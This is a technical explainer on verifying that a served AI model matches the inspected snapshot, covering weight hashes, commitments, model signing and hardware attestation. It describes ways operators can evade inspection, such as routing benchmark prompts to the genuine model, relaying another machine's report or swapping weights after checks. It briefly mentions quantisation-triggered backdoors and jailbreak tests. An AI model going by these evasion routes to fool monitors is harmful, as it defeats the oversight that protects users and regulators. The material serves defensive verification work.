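# Proving That a Deployed AI Model Is the One That Was Inspected: Weight Hashes and Remote Attestation

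## What has to be proved, and with what tools?

Most people who use a large AI model reach it through a company's online service, and they have only the company's word for which model produced the answer. Remote attestation of AI models is a group of techniques meant to provide evidence instead. It combines a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced and the model computes with) and signed reports from the hardware running the model. Its main use is in safety testing, because a test result helps the public only if the public then receives answers from the model that the testers examined.

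In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its files. Suppose a reader of CAISI's findings in Brazil buys access to "DeepSeek V4 Pro" from a hosting company in Singapore. The company may run exactly the model that CAISI tested, or it may run a compressed copy, a retrained one or a different model under the same name. In each case, the customer sees only text. The model's safeguards may also be gone. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI warned that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

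When a model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights secret, only the developer knows whether the model released to the public has the same weights as the one outsiders tested beforehand. US AISI and UK AISI, the two countries' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period of access before its public release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, ran its question-and-answer tests on the later of two pre-release checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

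Every such case involves three parties. The operator is the company or state body that runs the service and claims that it uses the inspected model. The inspector tests the snapshot, which is the set of weight files exactly as they stood when tested, and publishes a result. The relying party is the user, regulator or foreign government that wants proof. In the example, these are the Singapore host, CAISI and the Brazilian customer. A developer that serves its own model is also an operator. This section treats the operator as the party whose claim may be false.

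### Why the served model might differ

The most obvious motive for serving a different model is money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a host that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, but serves the 70-billion version or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so needs less memory. When the requested variant is busy, a host may also send requests to a less busy one with different fine-tuning, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Hosts also make mistakes, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists accidental deployment of the wrong version and mixed-up audit results among the things that a proof of identity would catch.

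Evasion is the motive that should worry an inspector most. An operator can compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, send the matches to the genuine model and give everyone else the cheap one. It can also substitute at random. If the operator uses the specified model with probability *p* and an alternative otherwise, the user receives answers *y* to a prompt *x* from the mixture

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x),

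and as *p* approaches 1, Cai and colleagues note, the mixture becomes harder to tell from the real thing by sampling.

Some evidence suggests that substitution occurs in practice, at least among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resale services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's stylistic fingerprint. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so these results can't be generalized to large hosting companies. Harmfulness scores through the resellers ranged from well below the official value to nearly double it, so a safety test run through an unverified endpoint may measure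 a different model.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour may come from an unstable service, and that a fingerprint matching another model is only probabilistic evidence of substitution. Neither finding establishes what the operator intended. Intent is secondary for the relying party, because it didn't get the inspected model whether the substitution was an honest mistake or fraud.

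The proposal to answer this doubt with hardware is a few years old. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and several dozen co-authors from companies, universities and policy institutes asked how AI developers could move from stating principles to making claims that outsiders can check. They listed remote attestation among the hardware mechanisms, and one of their examples was assurance that a cloud AI service is not running a weaker model than advertised. At the time, protected execution was available on general-purpose processors but not on specialised AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues have since built a prototype that ties an inspector's result to the model behind a user's answer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider the same question for treaties between rival states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

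### The chain of proof

To get from CAISI's test to a single answer on a screen in Brazil, the relying party needs five statements to hold together:

1. The files that the inspector tested have this hash.
2. The server loaded those files.
3. The rest of the serving stack (all the software that turns weights and a request into an answer) and the configuration match what the inspector tested.
4. This answer came from that server.
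5. The same holds for all users, and it continues to hold over time.

Configuration here means whatever shapes the answers besides weights and code: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), sampling settings (which govern how the model picks each word), filters, tools and routing rules. Differences in configuration can change test results even when all the testers are honest. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It attributes this to differences in system prompt, scaffolding (the program around the model that gives it tools) and the amount of text the model may use.

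The last statement, about the single answer, is easy to overlook. An operator could run the inspected model on one server, show reports from that server to anyone who asks, and let a router, the software that decides which model or machine handles a request, send most of the traffic to other machines. The statement also fails if the operator substitutes another model at random or serves the inspected one only to inspectors. One user's successful check therefore proves little about the next user's session.

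### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length from it. SHA-384, a common choice, gives 384 bits, or 96 characters in the usual notation. The same file always gives the same hash, and a change to any single bit gives an unrelated one. Applied to the snapshot, the function yields the weight hash. (Large files call for a tree of hashes, so that a machine can check them block by block.)

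The function must also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody should be able to find two different files with the same hash. For an n-bit hash, the generic search takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, which for SHA-384 is 2^192, far beyond any computer. This is a stricter requirement than preventing someone from finding a second file to match a snapshot that someone else has already fixed, which would take about 2^384 attempts. The stricter requirement is needed because the operator often supplies the snapshot, and could otherwise prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash before handing over the harmless one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore make collision resistance a condition of their protocol.

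A published hash can serve as a commitment, which fixes a choice without revealing it. An operator can publish the hash of its secret weights, and an inspector who later receives the files can recompute the hash to check whether anything has changed. If the committed text is short and guessable, such as a one-line system prompt, the operator needs to hash it together with a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched.

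A digital signature shows who vouches for a message, which a hash alone does not. The signer computes it from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the message and that nobody has altered the message since. An inspector can sign a statement that the model with a given weight hash obtained certain test results. Anyone relying on that statement still has to trust the inspector, because the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true.

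### Enclaves and attestation reports

Everything so far concerns files at rest. Evidence about a running machine has to come from the machine itself, which the operator controls. Enclaves are designed to get around this problem. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine, often a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version from the hardware up. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the owner's management software never holds, and detects that software's attempts to swap or replay memory.

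As the enclave starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a measurement, a hash of the software and settings loaded into it. It does this page by page (a page is a small block of memory), folding each one into a running value:

new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

Altering one byte or changing the loading order changes the measurement. The measurement covers only what is present at launch, so it excludes files read from disk after boot, which often include the weights. To prove that the server loaded the snapshot, the measured software must therefore hash the weights itself.

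The attestation report is a signed statement, about a kilobyte long in AMD's case, that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the software inside the enclave can choose. The signing key derives from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture, and a chain of certificates links it to AMD. The relying party therefore has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, whether or not it trusts the operator.

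The standard vocabulary for such checks comes from *RFC 9334*, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet protocols. The document separates the verifier, who appraises the report, from the relying party, who acts on the verdict, though one organisation may do both. It also describes how to stop an operator from replaying an old report. The checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use, and the machine includes it in the signed data. If the nonce comes back, the signature is newer than the nonce, but the measurements it covers may be older, because values collected at boot can be stored until someone asks for them. An attacker who broke into the enclave's software after launch would leave those measurements unchanged.

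To interpret a measurement, the relying party must compare it with a reference value, which is the measurement that an approved machine should show, published in advance. Asad and colleagues point out that outsiders can compute this value themselves only if the software builds identically every time, since even a timestamp embedded in a program changes the result. Who publishes the value matters just as much. If only the operator does, a match shows only that the machine runs what the operator chose, which the relying party had no reason to doubt.

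Reference values, inspection results and weight hashes need to be recorded where everyone sees the same ones. A transparency log is a public record to which anyone with permission can add entries, but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. If relying parties accept only logged values, an operator cannot secretly approve a special server version for one customer or country. The operator can still approve one by logging it, and this will go unnoticed unless somebody reads the log.

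Enclaves were designed for customers who rent computers in the cloud and want to keep their data from the cloud company. These customers write the software inside the enclave, so they have good reason to trust it. According to Asad and colleagues, the design assumes, among other things, that this software is trustworthy and that whoever has physical custody of the hardware won't tamper with it. When the question is which AI model a service runs, the operator chooses the software, and a large operator may also own the building that houses the hardware. Both assumptions then depend on trusting the party being checked. Independent review of the measured code can justify trust in the software. Physical custody is a harder problem, and it matters most when the relying party is a rival state.

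### Identity, integrity and safety

Discussions of "verified models" tend to run together three separate claims. Identity means that the service uses the same weights as the snapshot. Integrity means that it computes correctly with them and returns the result unaltered. Safety means that the resulting system behaves well. (Zhang and colleagues use "model provenance integrity" for the tie between an advertised model and the one that answers, which in these terms is identity.)

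A weight hash supports only the claim of identity. The hash will still be correct if a server loads the right file but skips part of the calculation to save time, or if a software fault corrupts the output. Attestation of the serving stack provides partial evidence of integrity because it shows which program did the computing, but it does not show that the program is free of errors. Asad and colleagues illustrate this limit with a backdoored software image. The chip will measure and sign the image like any other, and the relying party will learn of the backdoor only if someone has examined the image and recorded its measurement.

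Evidence of safety has to come from the inspector's work. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for international agreements, between verifying that models and their outputs "were generated as claimed" and verifying that the declared models have the required properties. Even a verified test score doesn't show that the test captures the danger the rule was written for. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that society usually cares about the general ones. Equality of two hashes is about as narrow as a property can be. A mismatch doesn't show that the model is unsafe either, since repairing a dangerous flaw in the weights changes the hash and makes the check fail, just as careless retraining would.

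## How does a hash identify a model?

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and two people who want to compare hashes must first agree on which files to hash. Weights take up most of the folder's space, and publishers split them into several large files called shards. The folder also contains some small files. The architecture file, often named config.json, records the number and size of the model's layers. The tokenizer turns text into the numbered units the model works on, and the chat template arranges the system prompt and the user's message in the layout the model learned in training.

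An inspector who hashed only the shards would miss changes in the small files. Swapping the tokenizer changes the input the weights receive, and Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point to backdoors that sit entirely in the chat template. The usual remedy is a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file. The manifest's own hash then identifies the whole folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models, where verification fails after the user deletes config.json, even though the weights are intact. The manifest also prevents users from combining genuine files that don't belong together, which Red Hat notes they could do if each file had only its own signature.

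### Getting the same value twice

Two parties get the same hash only if they hash the same bytes in the same order. Hashing the second shard before the first, or adding a space to the manifest, gives an unrelated value. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool for checking model files before loading them, therefore sorts the manifest's entries and fixes the separators between them. Stray files can also cause a mismatch. IBM tells people who check its signed Granite weights to make sure they haven't added or removed any files, and its instructions exclude the download software's housekeeping files from the check.

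Two files can contain identical weights but have different hashes. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the common safetensors format as a header that records where each tensor (a block of weights) begins, followed by the raw numbers. Storing the same tensors in a different order changes the bytes and therefore the hash. Liu and Tsai found that a newer release of a conversion program reproduced a model's weights exactly but wrote different descriptive data into the file, while the release the publisher had named reproduced the whole file. When they compared quantised files, whose headers can include a file path from the publisher's computer, they hashed each tensor separately and left out the header.

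Tinfoil, a company that serves open models from enclaves, instead standardizes how the model's files are packaged. Its software downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums, arranges the folders in a standard way and packs everything into a read-only disk image (Tinfoil, 2026). Anyone who repeats these steps should get the same hash. An inspector who publishes a hash must also publish the procedure, because a different procedure gives a different hash for the same model.

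### A tree of hashes for a 140 GB model

With a single hash, checking any part of a 140 GB model means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Tinfoil builds its trees with dm-verity, a component of the Linux operating system. The following numbers come from the format in the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page.

Dividing 140 GB into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) gives about 34 million blocks. The SHA-256 function turns each block into a 32-byte hash, and 128 of these hashes fill a new 4 KB block. Hashing the new blocks in the same way produces the next level, and this repeats until only one block remains. The hash of that block is the Merkle root.

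| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 17 | 70 KB |
| Fourth level | 1 | 4 KB |

The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. Tinfoil built the image and the tree for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, in under 14 minutes.

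To check one block of the model, a machine hashes it and compares the result with the block's entry in the first level. It then hashes the first-level block that contains the entry and compares the result with the corresponding entry in the second level, and so on up to the root. The check takes five hash computations over 20 KB of data. An attacker who alters a block must also alter its entry, which changes the hash of the block holding that entry, and so on up to the root. The root has to come from a trustworthy source because the tree has no higher level to check it against.

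A server can use the tree to check blocks as it reads them. An outside checker might be tempted to test only a random sample, and this works well if the operator has swapped in a different model, because almost every block will be wrong. It works badly against small edits. If the operator has altered *m* of *N* blocks and the checker opens *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

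P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With a single altered block this comes to k/N, so a checker who opens 1% of the model has a 1% chance of noticing.

### Open weights and secret weights

DeepSeek's weights are public, so the Brazilian customer, or any expert acting for them, can download the version that CAISI tested, compute its hash themselves and compare it with the hash that the Singapore host reports. The customer must not get the expected hash from the host. *Caleta* (2026), a tool for documenting how people run models locally, says that any such comparison is only as secure as how the checker obtained the expected hash.

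When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't recompute the hash. If the developer publishes a hash and its servers later report the same value, this shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer computed the hash, but it may not be the file that was inspected. For its customers' private models, Tinfoil claims only that users can verify that they get the same model every time. To connect the hash with a test result, the inspector must hash the same file that it loads and tests. An inspector who works through the developer's online service has no access to the file, and a hash that the developer supplies afterwards could belong to any file. The developer could supply the wrong hash by mistake when there are several pre-release checkpoints, as there were in SecureBio's case.

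A hash can give something away about a model, because it lets people test a guess they already have. Nobody can guess billions of weights from scratch, but a competitor who suspects that a "proprietary" model is really an unmodified open one can hash the open models until one matches. Someone with a stolen file can also confirm that it is genuine. Small files are more exposed, because an outsider can try out plausible versions of, for example, the architecture file. If a manifest lists a separate hash for each file, the outsider can test guesses one file at a time.

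A salted commitment prevents this. The developer picks a secret random string *r* of 256 bits (the salt), joins it to the hash *h* of the snapshot and publishes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ h).

The inspector, who has computed *h* from the tested file, receives *r* in confidence and checks that *h* and *r* together give *c*. An outsider who holds the right file can't confirm it without *r*, and trying every possible value would take up to 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance still binds the developer to the snapshot. Each commitment needs a fresh salt, because two identical commitments would reveal that two services use the same model. The dm-verity format also includes a salt, but it doesn't serve this purpose, since anyone recomputing the root has to know it.

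### When an honest copy has a different hash

Operators have ordinary reasons to change the files they serve, and these changes alter the files' hash. They quantise weights to save memory, convert them to the format their software reads, or rearrange them to suit a particular chip. They may also merge an adapter, a small set of extra weights from later fine-tuning, into the main ones. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving facts about a model without revealing it. In that system, even recompiling the model invalidates every earlier proof.

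Some of these changes matter more to an inspector than others. Rearranging the weights leaves the numbers themselves unchanged, so anyone who knows the arrangement can undo it and compare. Merging an adapter produces a retrained model, so the old test results no longer apply. Quantisation is harder to judge because it permanently discards information, yet the copy can be almost indistinguishable from the original in use. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. The same method is about 98% accurate when the models are unrelated.

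Models that write similar prose can still differ in their refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their own 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't simply safer. Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite shift in a test where Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer. According to an automated judge, the original went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%. The third model showed no significant shift, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

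Kaya also added random errors of the same size to the weights. Their average effect was close to zero, so the shifts came from the specific rounding errors in the copies. A 4-bit format from other software caused no shift in Llama or Qwen. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict whether a copy has kept its safeguards, and each copy needs its own comparison with the original. Larger models may be more robust than these small ones. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested 4-bit copies of eight even smaller models. A keyword detector recorded a 4.7-percentage-point drop in refusals, while a measurement calibrated against human judgements showed a 2.6-point rise in compliance with harmful requests.

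The safest course is for the inspector to test and hash the copy that the operator will serve. If only the original was tested, someone has to show at least that the copy derives from it, for instance by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes, or by performing the conversion inside an enclave that signs the result. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. None included enough detail about how the files were made for an outsider to be sure of reproducing them.

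Liu and Tsai found that the same quantisation program, given the same weights, produced different bytes on an Apple processor and an Intel-type one for three of the four formats they tried. Some processors round once where others round twice, which occasionally makes the program choose a different scale for a group of weights. The two versions predicted text about equally well, scoring 10.750 and 10.744 on a standard measure. A single compiler setting made them identical. In a separate trial on published models, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after supplying the settings that the publisher had left out.

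A looser comparison would tolerate such differences. *modelDNA* (2026) computes a similarity score from a sample of the weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scores 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model. This is useful for tracing a model's ancestry, but it can't replace the hash where the operator may be dishonest, because a measure that tolerates rounding errors must also tolerate malicious changes of the same size. Liu and Tsai changed how a model completes "the opposite of hot is" with edits so small that all three of their statistical tests missed them.

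Even an exact reproduction proves only that the conversion was done as claimed. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised, so the original can pass inspection while a faithful copy is dangerous. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt at such an attack, using published code on a small model, didn't succeed, but the possibility is still another reason for inspectors to test the copy itself.

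### What a signature on the files proves

Publishers have begun to sign their weight files so that downloaders can tell where the files came from. The main scheme comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a manifest of all the files and is stored separately, so that signing doesn't change the model. Publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate for that identity and leaves an entry in a public transparency log.

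The downloader recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and checks that the signer is the expected one. Without the last check, a valid signature from a stranger would pass. Passing all three shows that this publisher signed exactly these files, but not that the files are safe or that a signed quantised copy is faithful to its original. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who tampers with a model while quantising it can sign the result just as validly as an honest person. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each new version of the files also needs a new signature.

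In a hosted service, the Singapore host downloads the files and can check their signature, but the Brazilian customer has to trust that it did. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check on the serving side is still a manual task. A dishonest host could pass the check and then load something else, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". Even if the host is honest, the files could change after it checks them. Tinfoil considers a case where the software that manages the host's virtual machines alters the disk after the signature check but before the server reads the weights. The signature would remain valid, and the server would load the altered model.

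## How does attestation tie the hash to a running server?

According to Asad and colleagues, an enclave's launch measurement on a typical AMD machine covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), a small set of start-up files, the kernel command line (a line of text with boot settings) and the processor's initial state. The weights are usually stored on a disk that the system opens later, so the launch measurement would stay the same if the Singapore host replaced the model files and restarted the machine.

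An operator could avoid the problem by building the weights into the measured image. Tinfoil decided against this because most of an image is start-up and serving software that all its models share, so keeping each model on a separate disk lets it maintain a single image. Two other designs leave the weights on their own disk and use the launch measurement to cover software that later checks or hashes them.

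### Checking every block as the server reads it

Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, uses the Merkle root of the model's disk image and the dm-verity component of Linux. It works as follows:

1. Tinfoil builds the disk image and its hash tree, and obtains the 32-byte root.
2. It writes the root into the kernel command line.
3. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the command line along with the other boot software, so a different root produces a different measurement.
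4. The kernel opens the model disk through dm-verity, using the root from the command line.
5. The inference server, an open-source program called vLLM, reads the weights. dm-verity checks each block against the root. If the block passes, vLLM receives it. Otherwise vLLM receives a read error and no data.

The attestation report can therefore cover weights that the server hasn't loaded yet. Measuring the root alone isn't enough, because a modified kernel could skip the check against it. The measurement also has to cover the kernel code that enforces the check and the start-up instructions that tell vLLM to load its model only from this disk.

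The check happens during the read, so if a host alters the disk after an earlier signature check, the altered model fails to load. Outsiders don't have to review a special version of vLLM, because it needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system software with the same mechanism since 2013.

Verification requires 0.8% more storage for the hash tree and also slows loading. In Tinfoil's own tests, it made reading a model from fast solid-state drives take about 80% longer when none of the model was already in memory. This delay usually occurs only once, when the server starts. After the weights have reached the GPU's memory, dm-verity is no longer involved and inference runs at full speed. Tinfoil says that a newer Linux version makes these first reads roughly 35% faster, and plans to adopt it.

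The design also works for secret weights. The developer encrypts the disk and releases the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation, so Tinfoil can't read the model.

### Recording the hash while the server runs

The alternative is to let the server load whatever is on the disk and report what it loaded. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) outlines this approach for a secret model behind an open-source server. The launch measurement and the records of the running system cover the server's code. The server then hashes the weights and includes the digest in the evidence it sends to the relying party.

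The digest can go into the 64 bytes of the attestation report that the enclave's software fills in. It can also go into a run-time register, which works differently from a launch measurement. Intel's enclaves have one register that is fixed at launch and four that software can extend afterwards, but never overwrite:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ digest)

The final value depends on every digest added and on their order. The server sends a log of the entries, and the relying party repeats the calculation to check that the log leads to the value in the signed report. Removing an entry would break the match. A Linux component can produce such a log automatically by hashing files as programs open them and extending a register with each result. On AMD machines, a virtual TPM (software that imitates a separate security chip) can hold the registers.

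*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working system that reports the weight hash. The system uses an Intel enclave, an NVIDIA H100 GPU and models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Duddu and He built it to let several parties compute on private data, but those parties also needed to know which model had processed the data. The system hashes the weights, including those of an added adapter, once at startup and reuses the hash for every later answer.

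If the server hashes the weight file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host, which controls the disk, can supply the genuine file for the first read and a different one for the second. Duddu and He avoid this problem for the parties' input data by hashing the copy already in the enclave's protected memory. If the data are too large to keep there, the system checks them against the recorded hash at each access, much as dm-verity does. A server that reports a weight hash must likewise hash the exact bytes it is about to use.

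In either design, the relying party has to trust the chip manufacturer and the measured operating system. If the server reports the hash, the relying party also has to trust the server's code to hash the right bytes and report the true result. Imamura accepts this because the code is open for anyone to examine. With dm-verity, the kernel checks the blocks it reads from the model disk, so a bug in the server's loading code can't let a wrong one in. Somebody still has to review the server's code, because it could load the right weights and then not use them.

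A server with dm-verity can't start with the wrong model, while a server that only reports the model's hash will run any model, and a customer who doesn't compare the hash won't notice a substitution. But the reporting server's launch measurement stays the same for all models, so a reviewer can approve the serving software once and treat the weight hash as a separate value. With Modelwrap, the measurement changes whenever the model does.

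Neither design rechecks the weights once they are in memory, so if an intruder edits them there, the reported hash does not change.

### One connection from start to end

A valid report is useful to the Brazilian customer only if it comes from the machine that will answer. BlindLlama's *Attested TLS*, the documentation of an early private AI service, describes how a dishonest server could relay another machine's valid report, and the usual defence, which is to name the connection's encryption key in the report. (TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections.)

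On AMD hardware, a connection with this defence could run as follows:

1. When the enclave starts, its software generates a key pair. The private key stays in the enclave's encrypted memory.
2. The customer's software connects and sends a fresh nonce.
3. The enclave hashes its public key together with the nonce and asks the chip's security processor for a report that contains the result. SHA-512 produces exactly the 64 bytes available:

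   report data = SHA-512(public key ‖ nonce)

4. The security processor adds the launch measurement, the firmware versions and the enclave's security settings, and signs the whole report.
5. The customer's software receives the report and the public key, and obtains the certificates from AMD. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, the intermediate key certifies the chip's key, and the chip's key must have signed the report.
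6. The software compares the measurement with the reference value. It also recomputes the 64 bytes from the public key and its own nonce, and checks the firmware versions and settings.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

Several of these checks are easy to leave out, and a report that fails any of them can still carry a valid signature. Asad and colleagues advise keeping a copy of AMD's root certificate in the checking software, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one. The software should also consult AMD's list of revoked certificates and reject firmware versions with known flaws. It must confirm that debug mode is off, because debug mode gives the host a way into the enclave.

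A dishonest server that forwards the genuine enclave's report still can't decrypt the prompt. It can forward the encrypted prompt too, but then the genuine enclave produces the answer. Ordinary load balancers, which spread requests over many machines, can therefore stay outside the enclave. The defence fails if the encryption ends at a load balancer, because the host could then read the prompt and send it anywhere.

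The AI company Cohere automates these checks for one of its services. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's side runs them before sending any data and refuses the connection if any check fails. Cohere's web application also shows customers a green shield, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns them not to rely on it as proof, because nothing links the display to the connection that carries their data.

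The sequence can still mislead a customer if an attacker takes over the enclave's software before it requests the report. Asad and colleagues point out that the attacker could make the enclave put a key the attacker chose in the report. The hardware would sign the report, and every check would pass. The sequence also provides proof only to the customer who took part in it. To show someone else where a particular answer came from, the customer would need a signed receipt for that answer.

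### Who checks the evidence?

The steps above assume that the customer's own software examines the report. RFC 9334, the internet standard for attestation, also allows a passport model, in which the server sends the report to a third party that examines it and issues a signed token for the server to show to customers. In the standard's background-check model, the server sends the report to the customer, who can examine it or pass it to a verifier of their choice. Cohere uses both models, depending on the hardware.

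For Cohere's AMD machines, the program on the customer's side checks the processor's report itself but sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. The customer therefore has to trust AMD, NVIDIA and the checking program, which Cohere supplies. A customer who doubts Cohere would need to review that program or use an independent one.

For the Intel machines, a service called Intel Trust Authority sends the enclave a nonce, examines the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's software checks Intel's signature and the expiry time, but sends no nonce of its own. This simplifies the customer's task, but it also means that Intel both makes the processor and judges the evidence from it.

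Customers can ask Intel for proof that the components of its attestation service ran unmodified code inside Intel enclaves. Cohere says this protects them even against a rogue operator of the service. The proof is of little use to a customer who distrusts Intel, because it depends on Intel's hardware and keys. A government with that concern would do better to collect the raw evidence and apply its own rules, although it would still depend on the manufacturer's keys.

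A token shows that the machine satisfied a policy, which is a list of acceptable measurements and settings. Cohere publishes its policies as signed releases with entries in a public transparency log, and each token from Intel contains the name and hash of the policy applied. A pass therefore means that the machine matches a list Cohere approved, and the customer still needs to check whether that list is adequate.

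### Extending the proof to GPUs

Large models run mainly on GPUs, but the enclaves described so far cover only the main processor. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this mode works on the H100 from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's software and their own experiments.

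Each GPU contains a secret key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. The GPU uses this secret and measurements of its firmware to derive a key for signing reports. A report has room for 64 measurement records, covering items such as firmware and configuration. The checking software identifies the driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions, and compares the records with them one by one.

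A good GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running firmware that NVIDIA approved. It doesn't identify the model, so the weight hash has to come from the processor's report. The two reports must also be linked, or the host could combine a good processor report with a GPU report from another machine.

Software inside the processor's enclave provides this connection. NVIDIA's driver runs there and negotiates encryption keys with the GPU. Verification software in the same enclave checks the GPU's certificates and report before the GPU receives any work. The processor's measurement covers this software, so a relying party who accepts the measurement can also rely on the software's check of the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running enclaves across a cluster of machines, therefore treats the processor as the anchor of trust and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each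 machine.

Relying parties may lack the tools to check a GPU without NVIDIA's service. *EnclaveX* (2026) used Trustee, an open-source verification program, and reports that Trustee didn't fully support the measurements of NVIDIA's H200.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which adds no delay to individual requests. That is enough for a model's owner who wants to check a machine before sending it a decryption key, but a customer who connects three weeks later needs more recent evidence. On its AMD machines, Cohere's program sends a new nonce each time it fetches the service's encryption key.

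### What happens to the weights after the disk

On their way from the disk to the GPUs, the weights pass through several places with different protections.

| Place | Protection |
|---|---|
| Model disk | dm-verity checks each block, or the server hashes what it loads |
| Processor's enclave memory | The processor encrypts the memory and detects tampering |
| Shared buffer and link to the GPU | The enclave encrypts the data; the GPU decrypts them and checks for changes |
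| GPU memory | A hardware firewall blocks access by the host |
| Links between GPUs | The GPUs encrypt the traffic |

Only the first row involves a comparison with the weight hash. After that, the claim that these are still the inspected weights depends on every later protection working. The host can read and write the buffer, so the enclave encrypts the weights before placing them there, and a counter that changes with each transfer prevents the host from substituting an older encrypted block. Inside the GPU, the weights must be unencrypted so that the chip can compute with them.

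Gu and colleagues couldn't confirm all of this. The NVIDIA software that moves a program's data to the GPU is closed-source. They saw it use the expected encryption keys but rated the security of that route as unknown. They also found that NVIDIA encrypts the commands sent to the GPU but not the accompanying bookkeeping data. A malicious host could alter that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands, which wouldn't change the weights but could interfere with the computation.

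They also tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from the host. Almost all returned zero in confidential mode, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they matter. The researchers reported all their security findings to NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues' test machine had eight H100s but could use only one at a time in confidential mode, which is not enough for the largest models. NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation supports up to eight GPUs together and encrypts the links between them. Each GPU has its own key, so the relying party needs evidence about all eight. A model spread over several servers requires a report from each server and protected connections between them.

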